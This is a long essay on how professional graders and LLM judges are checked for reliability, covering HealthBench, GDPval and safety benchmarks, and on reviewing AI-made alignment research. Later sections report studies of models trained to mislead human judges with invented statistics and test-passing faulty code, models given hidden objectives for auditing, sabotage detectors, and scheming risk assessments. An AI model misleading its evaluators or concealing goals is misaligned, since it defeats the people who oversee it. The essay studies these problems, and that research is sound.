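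Another option is adjudication, in which the raters discuss their differences or a senior expert decides. This works well for slips and questions of fact, such as when one psychiatrist has overlooked a dangerous dose. Jafari and colleagues object that adjudication assumes there is a correct answer and would force one expert to abandon a clinical philosophy. The second objection seems too strong, because an examiner can apply a mark scheme without believing that it rewards the right things, and C could likewise report whether a reply meets A's standard. The developer would still have to choose the standard, and should not present that choice as a medical fact.

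Jafari and colleagues prefer to keep the disagreement as data. Raters would state their outlook in advance, and developers would store it with each score. A crisis line could then give more weight to clinicians whose approach suits its callers, and a human could review replies that divide the experts. Lin and colleagues similarly want automated evaluators to show several plausible judgements instead of one. Keeping different judgements preserves information that an average would lose, including differences that affect some users more than others. For example, strict boundaries may drive away people who have no other support, while loose ones may lead people to mistake the chatbot for a therapist.

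A developer who keeps the disagreement must still decide whether the chatbot should include a disclaimer. The developer also keeps the noise, because without repeat ratings there is no way to tell a considered objection from a score that the same psychiatrist would change the next day. If each of the three psychiatrists had rated 36 of the 360 replies a second time, it would have added only a tenth to their work and given at least a rough idea of how much of the disagreement was noise.

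## Professionals whose grades set the standard for AI benchmarks

Three psychiatrists could rate 360 chatbot replies themselves, but a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models, may need tens of thousands of grades, and new ones for every model. Developers therefore often pay professionals to grade a limited number of answers and use an LLM judge, a language model that grades AI output, for the rest. They usually justify using the judge by showing that it agrees with the professionals about as well as the professionals agree with each other.

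### Screening and instructing the graders

An early example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. Applicants ranked several model answers to the same prompt and flagged sensitive content, and the researchers preferred applicants who matched the researchers' labels about 75% of the time or more. Like the exam for X-ray readers, this tested whether people judged as the examiners did.

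The labellers OpenAI chose using a screening test later agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. A second group, hired without the test, agreed on about 77%. Other differences between the groups may explain the gap, but these figures provide no evidence that screening increased agreement.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* advises researchers to give annotators practice rounds with feedback, keep tasks short, and run a small pilot to find out whether disagreements come from unclear guidelines. It also warns against trying to define a vague concept exhaustively. Researchers at UCLA once focused so intently on agreement when classifying television violence that they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would have accepted these ratings, even though they were reliable.

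### Physicians grading health advice

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the company built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The physicians wrote a rubric for each of 5,000 health conversations. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar Chinese benchmark, reports that HealthBench's rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in total, typically 11 per conversation. HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 to check whether an answer meets each criterion.

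OpenAI checked GPT-4.1's yes-or-no decisions by having physicians make the same ones. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed these 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. A case is one criterion applied to one answer, and 94% of cases had exactly two graders. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Because they said yes 77% of the time, they would often have agreed by chance, and their kappa, which corrects for this, was only about 0.36.

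OpenAI reports agreement of 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between GPT-4.1 and physicians. These figures are lower than the 77.5% of cases without a split, probably because OpenAI's score gives the rarer "no" verdicts equal weight.

Unlike the psychiatrists, the physicians hardly differed in overall strictness, which explained 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. The choice of criterion explained 15.8%. The rest depended on the case or on chance, and nobody can separate the two because no physician graded the same case twice.

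Ambiguous or missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement among physicians. They disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or left out something they needed. They disagreed on 13.4% where medicine had no settled answer, about the same as the 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Benchmark writers could therefore get somewhat more agreement by adding details about the patient.

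OpenAI concluded that GPT-4.1 had reached "clinician-level agreement". Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, examined what this means for the 5,105 cases in which two physicians each graded whether an answer was factually accurate.

| GPT-4.1's verdict | Both physicians said accurate | Physicians split | Both said inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
| Inaccurate | 221 | 208 | 205 |

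GPT-4.1 and both physicians agreed on 3,380 cases. If they were right on all of these and GPT-4.1 was wrong on all the others, its accuracy was 66% and the physicians' was about 88%. But the same table is consistent with GPT-4.1 being right every time, which would make the physicians 78.5% accurate. Both extremes are unlikely, but the verdicts alone don't rule out either.

The table also shows that raw agreement can make a lenient grader look more reliable than it is. GPT-4.1 matched a physician's verdict 78.5% of the time, more often than two physicians matched each other (75.4%). A grader that called every answer accurate would have matched a physician slightly more often still (78.8%). When one physician called an answer inaccurate, the other called it accurate 58% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 71% of the time. After correction for chance, agreement is slightly higher between two physicians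 (a kappa of about 0.26) than between GPT-4.1 and a physician (about 0.24).

HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's 2026 successor to HealthBench, uses 525 conversations that clinicians started. *InclusionMed* (2026), another medical benchmark that includes it, reports scores adjusted for length because long answers can influence automated grading. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) reports that at least three physicians adjudicated every example, in three phases. This is more scrutiny than two separate verdicts, but adjudication produces a single answer, which can hide how much the physicians disagreed beforehand.

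The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's workspace for clinicians, while answers by doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. The criteria also came from doctors, so the result shows that the model's answers contained more of what doctors ask for in a rubric, which may differ from what they do in practice. Kaul and Khurshid found that about 86% of the criteria on clinical facts and decisions came directly from guidelines or similar documents, whereas large studies find that doctors follow guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time. Doctors who depart from a guideline out of ignorance should lose marks, but those who have a good reason may lose them too. Data on patient outcomes could help distinguish the two cases.

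### Professionals comparing finished work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), also published by OpenAI, covers 44 occupations, from software developers to estate agents. Its experts needed at least four years' experience and had 14 on average. They also had to pass an interview, a background check, training and a quiz. They supplied tasks from their own work, and each task took a professional seven hours on average.

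The graders came from the same occupations and ranked unlabelled pieces of work by people and by models. As in comparative judgement, they only had to say which was better. They may sometimes have guessed which model produced a piece, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

To measure agreement, the researchers gave each comparison a score of 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie:

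agreement = 1 − |first grader's score − second grader's score|

If one grader records a win and another records a tie, that counts as half agreement. Agreement between human graders averaged 70.8%, and agreement between them and an LLM judge using GPT-5 was 65.7%. Two graders who tossed coins would agree 50% of the time, and the judge exceeded that level by only about three-quarters as much as the human graders did.

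The judge agreed with people less on work by OpenAI's more capable models, so it is least reliable on some of the comparisons that matter most to a developer. Patwardhan and colleagues link the lower agreement to evidence that models favour their own output.

Even without bias, the graders' errors affect the results. If every comparison has a right answer, there are no ties and graders err independently, 70.8% agreement means that each grader is right about 82% of the time. A model whose work was truly better in 10% of comparisons would then appear to win 24%, because graders would wrongly prefer it more often than they wrongly rejected it. These errors pull every win rate towards 50%, so a weak model looks closer to the professionals than it is. They have little effect on a result near 50%, such as that of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, whose work graders rated at least as good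 as the human's on 47.6% of tasks.

OpenAI wanted an automatic judge because human grading took so long. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and each model needed nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 in all. Ranking several pieces of work at once would save time, but testing a new model would still be slow and expensive.

### The limit that human noise sets

Noisy human grades also limit how good an LLM judge can appear. Suppose an expert's ratings have a reliability (here an ICC) of 0.49. A judge that perfectly reproduced the part of the ratings that colleagues share would still miss the expert's own noise, so its expected correlation with this expert would be:

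highest expected correlation = √reliability = √0.49 = 0.70

A judge could exceed 0.70 by luck in a small sample or by copying this expert's quirks, but not by being better at the task. A judge with a correlation of 0.60 may therefore be close to the best possible result. Developers also have little room to distinguish an excellent judge from a fairly good one.

Two such experts would correlate at only 0.49, because both are noisy. A judge can have a higher correlation if it is less noisy than they are, or if a developer compares it with the average of several experts. The table shows the expected correlations for experts with a reliability of 0.49.

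| Judge | With one expert | With the average of three | With the average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the shared part without noise | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Is as noisy as one expert | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The judge in the second row is no better than any of the experts. It agrees more closely with their average than they do with each other only because the average is a less noisy target. For a fair comparison, the developer should leave out one expert at a time and check whether that expert or the judge is closer to the average of the others.

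Borgohain and Mariathas report that a jury of language models reached an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.47 on MedHELM, a large medical benchmark, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. They attribute the difference to the models' greater consistency, not to better judgement.

A judge may also have an advantage over a single person because it can answer with a percentage. If 70% of people prefer reply B to reply A, their individual choices, counted as 0 or 1, have an average squared error of 0.21 against that share. A judge that estimates the share at 60% has a squared error of only 0.01, but it may know no more about the replies than the people do. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained language models to estimate such shares, but the training labels came from another language model that played different characters. Their main results therefore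 show how well the judges predicted a simulated population.

### What averaging leaves in

Averaging more graders raises reliability in a predictable way, according to the Spearman-Brown formula:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

r is the reliability of one grader and k is the number of graders. If r is 0.30, the average of three graders has a reliability of 0.90 / 1.60 = 0.56, and the average of ten has a reliability of 3.00 / 3.70 = 0.81. Reaching 0.90 would take 21 graders. The essay examiners' averages became more reliable in the same way.

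Like the ICC, the formula counts biases that graders share as reliability. Suppose quality explains 15% of the variation in one grader's scores, a shared liking for long answers another 15%, and individual noise the remaining 70%. If length is unrelated to quality, averaging several graders' scores has the following effect.

| Graders | Reliability of their average | Correlation of their average with quality |
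|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| A very large number | Almost 1 | 0.71 |

Even a huge panel's average would correlate with quality at only 0.71, because the liking for length remains.

A developer who tested two LLM judges against the panel of ten could then choose the wrong one. A judge that measured quality perfectly and ignored length would have a correlation of 0.64 with the panel's average, while one that favoured longer answers, as the panel did, would reach 0.90. If the developer then trained a model to score well with the second judge, the model would probably learn to write longer answers.

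### How many graders each item needs

A developer with a limited budget has to choose between more items and more raters per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes how researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology simulated this choice with ratings of toxic comments, unsafe chatbot conversations and tweets about jobs. They varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500, then checked how reliably each combination distinguished between two models.

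Researchers have found that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that reliable results often need more than ten. A developer who wants to measure how often a model matches the majority verdict usually does better to add items, while one who wants to capture the range of opinion needs more raters on each item.

If 60% of people would call a comment toxic, a panel of three will reach that verdict 65% of the time, and two such panels will agree with each other only 54% of the time. Even a panel of 11 will reach it only 75% of the time. A majority label on such a comment is therefore weak evidence of how people see it. Over many comments these errors partly cancel out, so labelling more comments can make up for small panels when only the majority view matters.

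Korn and Welty report that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if the developer divides them well, for example by having ten raters each judge the same 100 items. But they mostly studied judgements that ordinary people can make quickly. Having ten graders judge each GDPval comparison would take more than ten hours of professional time per comparison, and the best number of raters per item for toxic comments may not be the best for legal briefs or engineering drawings.

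### When a judge ranks well but scores too high

Experts sometimes agree closely. In Jin, Zhang and colleagues' *FUSE* (2026), three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 conversations for how well a model resisted pressure to give dangerous help, and 50 replies for how harmful they were. They didn't know which model had produced each one or how the LLM judge had scored it.

| What they scored | ICC between experts | Judge's rank correlation with the experts' average | Judge's average score minus the experts' |
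|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to pressure | 0.912 | 0.777 | +23.8 |
| Harmfulness | 0.853 | 0.627 | +18.4 |

The scores run from 0 to 100. The judge ranked the items in roughly the same order as the experts, but it rated models as more resistant to pressure, and more harmful when they failed, than the experts did. Subtracting a constant would not correct this, because the gap on resistance was 17 points for conversations the judge rated safe and 40 points for those it rated unsafe. A developer could use such a judge, with some caution, to compare models, but not to decide whether a model has reached a required score.

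A judge can follow the experts' consensus more closely than the experts follow each other, though Jin and colleagues write that it cannot. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of three experts with these ICCs would have a reliability of about 0.97 on resistance and 0.95 on harmfulness, so a noise-free judge could reach correlations of roughly 0.98 and 0.97 with that average. Noise in the experts' ratings therefore explains little of the judge's shortfall. Experts who agree this well give a developer a much stricter test of the judge than HealthBench's physicians could.

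### Testing whether a model can replace a person

Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed a formal version of the fair comparison in 2025, called the alternative annotator test. A researcher has at least three people and the model label the same items, then leaves out one person at a time. For each item, the researcher checks whether the model's label or the left-out person's label is closer to the remaining people's labels. The model may do slightly worse than the person, by a margin set in advance, because it costs less. It passes if it stays within this margin for at least half of the people and the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

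Suppose the margin is 10 percentage points. The model is at least as close as Ann on 70 of 100 items, and Ann is at least as close as the model on 75, with ties counting for both. The model is 5 points behind, which is within the margin, but with only 100 items that result could easily be luck. The same percentages on 1,000 items would be good evidence that the model is within the margin. Most HealthBench cases have only two graders, too few for this test.

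Passing means that the model can stand in for a typical member of this group on this task, shared mistakes included.

A judge that passes on one task may fail on another. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 language models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 sets of human judgements. The table gives some results for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested, though newer models may do better. The last column compares individual raters with the combined verdict of all raters.

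| What the judge rated | Statistic | GPT-4o | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency of summaries (QAGS) | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES-990) | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |
| English-German translations (WMT 2020) | Rank correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Recipes | Rank correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |

Bavaresco and colleagues call the last column an upper bound, but GPT-4o exceeded it on recipes. The noise in a single person's judgements lowers the figure in that column, so a more consistent judge can score higher.

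Every model's ratings on a scale correlated better with non-experts' ratings than with experts'. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts may rely more on surface features, which models also pick up. The models also matched human judgements more closely on human-written text than on machine-generated text, which is what LLM judges mainly grade. Some of the worst results, on safety and toxicity, are partly due to models refusing to answer, because the researchers replaced missing verdicts with random ones.

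Bavaresco and colleagues recommend checking an LLM judge against human judgements on each new task before using it. They add that people and models may agree because they share a bias, so the people may need checking too. For HealthBench, a developer could use Leike's method of planting flaws, such as a wrong dose, in the answers to be graded, then count how many the physicians and the LLM judge each missed.

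## Reviewers of AI research that cannot be checked directly

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, involves many judgements that researchers may be unable to check directly. For example, researchers who judge an advanced AI system safe to release may find out whether they were right only by releasing it, whereas a physician who overlooks a planted overdose can look up the correct dose afterwards. AI systems are beginning to do some of this research.

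Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, examine a plan in which each generation of AI does research to help people decide whether the next one is safe. This research leads to an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new system isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). They assume that the AI doing the research isn't scheming either, but argue that the assessment could still be convincing and badly wrong, because it depends partly on fuzzy tasks for which human judgement is systematically flawed.

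One such task is deciding what a test measures. Researchers can't safely put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm, so they measure something related, such as its honesty in an experiment, and judge how relevant the result is to its behaviour elsewhere. Another task is combining many uncertain results into a single probability. Other sciences can tolerate some bad judgement because later experiments expose the mistakes. In AI research, an overly optimistic assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone notices the error.

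### Why errors might go unnoticed

Research by people has the same weakness, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons for expecting errors in research done by AI to be harder to spot.

The most important factor is optimisation for approval. Developers train AI systems to produce work that people rate highly, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones that people miss. Suppose each flawed paper has either a calculation error, which reviewers miss 10% of the time, or a mistaken assumption, which they miss 90% of the time. If training teaches an AI to make the two errors in the proportions that got past the reviewers, the mix changes as follows.

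| | Papers with a calculation error | Papers with a mistaken assumption | Flawed papers that pass review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 26 of 100 |
| After training | 31 | 69 | 65 of 100 |

The reviewers' skill has not changed, but they now miss most of the flawed papers. Training might also make flawed papers rarer, so the total number of errors could still fall.

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments, using scores from a judge no stronger than itself. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, stood in for the human expert. Opus's scores for the plans rose at first but began to fall within a few hundred training steps. Because the expert was also a model, the experiment shows that the two judges' scores diverged, but not necessarily that the plans got worse.

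AI systems may also make unfamiliar kinds of mistake. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model taking it. A reviewer who saw the file name would probably spot the problem, and bizarre mistakes can be easier to notice than ordinary ones. Mistakes are more dangerous where nobody looks for them. For example, language models can sometimes identify who wrote a text from subtle clues, so the style of a test might reveal to the model that it is being tested.

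Errors in AI-made papers are also likely to be correlated, because the same model, or models with similar training, may write all of them. Suppose researchers start by thinking there is a 50% chance that a system is scheming. Ten papers each report a test that a safe system always passes and a scheming one passes half the time. If the tests are independent and the system passes all ten, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten tests rely on the same theory of how AI systems work, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming system would pass every test. The probability of scheming then falls only to about 9%, and an eleventh test of the same kind would hardly change it.

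The volume of research makes these connections harder to find and leaves reviewers less time for each paper. A team with 100 hours can spend ten hours on each of ten papers, but half an hour on each of 200. Finally, research on much more capable systems may use concepts that people don't understand at all.

These are mostly arguments about what is likely, and the paper doesn't measure how many errors reviewers miss. Some of the reasons also have an upside. If 50 papers share a flaw, finding it once exposes all 50, and developers can use AI to check papers as well as write them. Bowkis and colleagues think that selecting and training judges more carefully probably won't be enough, because human judgement has fundamental limits. The history of science gives them some support, because whole professions have been wrong for decades, but it doesn't show how much any particular kind of error would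 fall with better training.

### Research that experiments can correct

The problem is more serious the more alignment research needs this sort of judgement. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people evaluate it. For some research, they only need to check whether a number has gone up. In what he calls normal science, which includes physics, biology and mathematics, they have to interpret results, but they can keep correcting their views through experiments and proofs. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or predictions about the distant future, they can only think and argue, and they can't see the answer when they need it.

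Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about the large part of alignment research that resembles normal science. For instance, researchers found that training a language model to write insecure code made it misbehave in unrelated ways. Anyone with an explanation for this can test it on the model and examine the model's internals far more easily than a neuroscientist can examine a brain. People have a good record of judging such work. Companies that want to automate biology or physics will also have to solve many of the same evaluation problems.

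Carlsmith is more doubtful about conceptual research, which includes devising safety strategies and working out how future systems might go wrong. Philosophers often agree on which papers are good while disagreeing about the answers, and he thinks even their agreement on quality is limited. He hopes to automate empirical research first, then use it to find better ways of judging conceptual research.

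Carlsmith and Bowkis and colleagues partly agree. Carlsmith accepts that any safety case is partly conceptual, because somebody has to put the evidence together. Bowkis and colleagues accept that science corrects itself where hypotheses are easy to test, but they are less willing than Carlsmith to count empirical alignment work among those areas, because it involves many small judgements, such as which kinds of misbehaviour to look for. The feedback Carlsmith relies on also comes from systems that people can safely test now, and even a flawless experiment on one of them may not show what a more capable system would do.

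### Training a model to win approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with people to test whether training language models for approval makes their errors more convincing. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually means training a reward model to imitate people's ratings, then training a language model to score well with it. For programming, where they had too few ratings, the researchers instead rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, because people tended to check programs that way.

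Both tasks had known answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests (34 on average). Thirty-five freelancers judged the answers and ten students judged the programs. The judges practised on warm-up examples, had their error rates checked and earned more for correct verdicts. They had three minutes per question and could see the passage, or ten minutes per program and could run it.

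| Task | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF | All verdicts that were wrong, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training made the model hardly any more accurate, but the judges approved its work more often. With the reward model built for the task, they did worse than chance. The trained model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more coherent arguments, and its faulty programs often passed every test a judge wrote. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain their errors.

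The judges also made some of the same mistakes. Their verdicts on programs correlated at 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with correctness. If their errors were only random, verdicts that agreed this closely could correlate at about 0.79 with correctness.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that bugs in the training caused much of the effect. Their longer post, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, explains that the code cut each passage to 482 tokens (words or parts of words), though passages averaged about 5,000, so the model usually didn't have the information it needed to answer. When they reran the training, the model chose A almost every time, or B almost every time. The reward models were never given the passage, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right.

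The critics then repeated the experiment for the general reward model, with full passages, a newer language model and a prompt to reason step by step. Accuracy rose along with the reward. They attribute the original result in this setting entirely to the missing text. But when they cut the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower and still didn't fall as the reward rose, so the choice of model or the prompt must matter too. They didn't rerun the programming experiment, where the cuts affected only about 30% of the problems, and they would be somewhat surprised if the bugs explained most of the effect there.

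The original researchers replied that, like many developers, they cut long texts, and that they hid the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to read it. Their paper mentioned neither choice and presented the training as standard practice.

The dispute is about how the model came to be misleading. The critics didn't repeat the part with human judges, and the bugs don't change the fact that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained model. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, especially since it used small, now old models. It may be better evidence about the situation that worries Bowkis and colleagues, because a reward model without access to the passage, like a reviewer of conceptual research, has nothing to check an argument against.

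### Authors who judge AI's answers to their own questions

Reviewers of research papers have more time than these judges but still often disagree. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave some submissions to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, random choices would lead to disagreement on 37.5% of them, so the real committees had a kappa of only about 0.33.

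This also makes the conference's decisions a weak standard for judging AI reviewers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that an automated reviewer agreed with conference decisions about as well as human reviewers agreed with each other. The automated reviewer could reach that level of agreement even if it shared the human reviewers' blind spots.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, looked for better-informed judges. They took research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents couldn't look up the original findings. The people who wrote the submissions, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' work.

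The authors gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had handled the programming and run hundreds of experiments, but relied on small, hand-picked or artificial data. One agent tried a few ways of using a model's internal signals and concluded that no such signal would help, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar failings.

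The reviewers were co-authors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But anyone can check whether a few failed attempts justify a claim that nothing works, so bias probably doesn't explain the rejections.

The case would be harder if an agent reached a different but equally well-argued conclusion. The original authors couldn't settle which paper was right, because their own findings are only their best answer.

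These papers were easy to reject, so they are limited evidence about the errors that Bowkis and colleagues fear. A reviewer who spots an obviously bad paper may still miss a subtle flaw in a well-written one. The agents also didn't try to impress, giving up their more attractive claims when the evidence went against them and hedging so heavily that one reviewer found the text hard to follow.

The AI reviewers are equally hard to assess. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewing tool never accepted a paper. It raised many of the objections that Kirgis and colleagues raised later, but it mixed fatal flaws with minor complaints and mostly gave a "weak reject" where they had no doubt the paper should be rejected. They point out that both papers were bad, so a tool that rejects everything would have looked just as good. The tool needs to be tested on papers of different quality.

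Other comparisons between human and AI reviewers give mixed results. In *MLReplicate* (2026), people reviewed ten AI-made papers that an automated system had accepted, and were much more critical than the system. But in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists compared reviews of papers in Nature and its sister journals, and judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human one for 48.6% of the papers. The AI reviewers raised more significant points but were wrong more often, again by the standard of another expert's opinion.

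Reviewers can sometimes check more than a paper's text. *FARS* (2026), which describes a system that writes research papers automatically, combines expert reviews with a check of each paper's source files. This check can expose an invented result that a reader of the paper might have no reason to doubt, but it can't show whether a genuine result supports the conclusion.

### Errors that someone has planted

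Errors planted in a paper can test a reviewer, much as the smoke machine at a smoke school tests an inspector. The machine produces real smoke, but Leike warned that planted errors are hard to make natural.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and together they found 93. The seven that they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Omissions are probably harder to catch because an inserted mistake may contradict something else on the page, but a reader has to know that a missing detail should be there. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so a tool could have found almost every inserted error by objecting to every sentence.

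AI reviewers have done much worse on natural errors. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a 2025 test called SPOT, which uses 91 errors in 83 published papers whose authors have acknowledged them. No model found more than 21.1% of the errors, and at most 6.1% of a model's objections matched an acknowledged error. Some of the other objections may have been right, since authors don't acknowledge every mistake.

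The two tests used different papers, and Litvak's systems are newer, so the gap between 71% and 21% doesn't prove that planted errors are easier to find. Researchers would have to run the same reviewers on both sets of papers to find out.

People can at least check that an error planted to test reviewers is a real error. For one of the benchmarks in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), people examined 58 of the planted errors and found 57 valid. Testers should also include harmless edits, to see whether reviewers respond to the flaw or to any change. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes a study of 133 accepted AI papers in which changes that undermined a paper's soundness and superficial edits did not differ significantly in their effect on automated reviewers' scores. Reviewers like these may write sensible comments, but their scores can't be used to judge whether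 the research is sound.

Testers can plant flaws in AI systems too. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what the objective was. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The exercise shows that auditors can find this kind of flaw with enough access. But the teams knew they were looking for something, and the researchers had chosen an objective they could describe and train into the model.

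Wen and colleagues found that a method that detects planted flaws can fail on flaws that nobody planted. Other researchers had built a detector that uses a model's internal activity, and it was almost perfect at recognising faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to sabotage code. A version of the same detector did little better than chance on faulty programs from Wen and colleagues' own model. The detector may have recognised activity that reflected the first model's training to cause harm, which would be absent from a model that was simply making mistakes.

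Human reviewers could be misjudged in the same way. In the earlier example, they would catch 74% of flawed papers in a test with 80 calculation errors and 20 mistaken assumptions. After the AI's errors changed, the reviewers would catch only 35% of its flawed papers, but their score on the old test would still be 74%.

Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise that would partly address this. One team prompts an AI to hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help. Because the first team looks for errors that people miss, these should be closer to the hard cases than randomly chosen errors would be. The exercise would still leave out any error that neither the first team nor its AI can think of.

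### Whether help makes judges more accurate

People who can't spot an error alone may be able to spot it with help, such as a debate. Two AI systems or people argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides between them. A flaw in an argument should be easier to see once an opponent points it out.

In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge disputed factual claims about Covid-19 with help from AI. People were more accurate after a debate between two AI systems than after advice from one. The improvement was larger for people who already held mainstream views than for sceptics.

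Earlier trials used questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) used human debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

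These are large gains, but the story contained the answer, and one debater always defended the correct answer. Debaters could also quote the story, so an honest one could often point to the decisive passage. An argument about future AI systems has no such text to quote, and both sides may be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues add that debate works by breaking a question into smaller ones that a person can judge. Some of the smaller questions will be fuzzy too, and nobody has a good method for combining the answers when their errors are correlated. Carlsmith doubts that debates would allow a crowd of untrained online workers to evaluate new research in string theory.

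In 2025 Rishub Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that an AI assistant made people more accurate overall at checking facts. But people relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. Reviewers of research may likewise do better with an assistant that finds the relevant data than with one that recommends rejection.

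An AI critic can also give a judge more work. If its objections are often wrong, as the AI reviewers' sometimes were, the judge has to decide which to believe. Wen and colleagues note that most research on such aids hasn't tested them on subtle, misleading errors, which are the ones people need help with.

There is little evidence on whether practice makes people better at this work. The debate trials compared kinds of help, and Wen and colleagues compared a model before and after training, so neither shows how trained judges differ from untrained ones. Wen and colleagues' judges were given warm-up examples and had their skill checked, but they still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers to questions.

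The closest evidence comes from AI judges. Ye and Benton repeatedly paused the training of their models, had a stronger model assess fresh examples of the models' work, and retrained the weaker judge on these assessments. For the alignment plans, training with this judge worked as well as training directly on the stronger model's scores, and used about a tenth as many of the stronger model's assessments. In a parallel experiment on short stories, a judge that learned only from scores was much easier to exploit than one that also learned from the written reasons. If people learn similarly, reviewers should get explanations with their marks, and should practise regularly on the latest AI systems' errors instead of a fixed set of old ones.

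Reviewers can practise in this way, and researchers can test an aid, only if somebody already knows the right answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of such answers. One is work that an expert can judge and a novice can't, with the expert's verdict as the standard. The other is research finished after the AI's training data ends, so the AI can't have memorised the result. Carlsmith suggests a version of this in which physicists from other fields use AI to reproduce recent results in string theory.

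For conceptual research, Carlsmith proposes planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, finding people who miss them, and checking whether an aid helps. This applies Leike's tampering to arguments. But the original argument may already contain a mistake that nobody has noticed, in which case a reader who objects to it will be scored as wrong.
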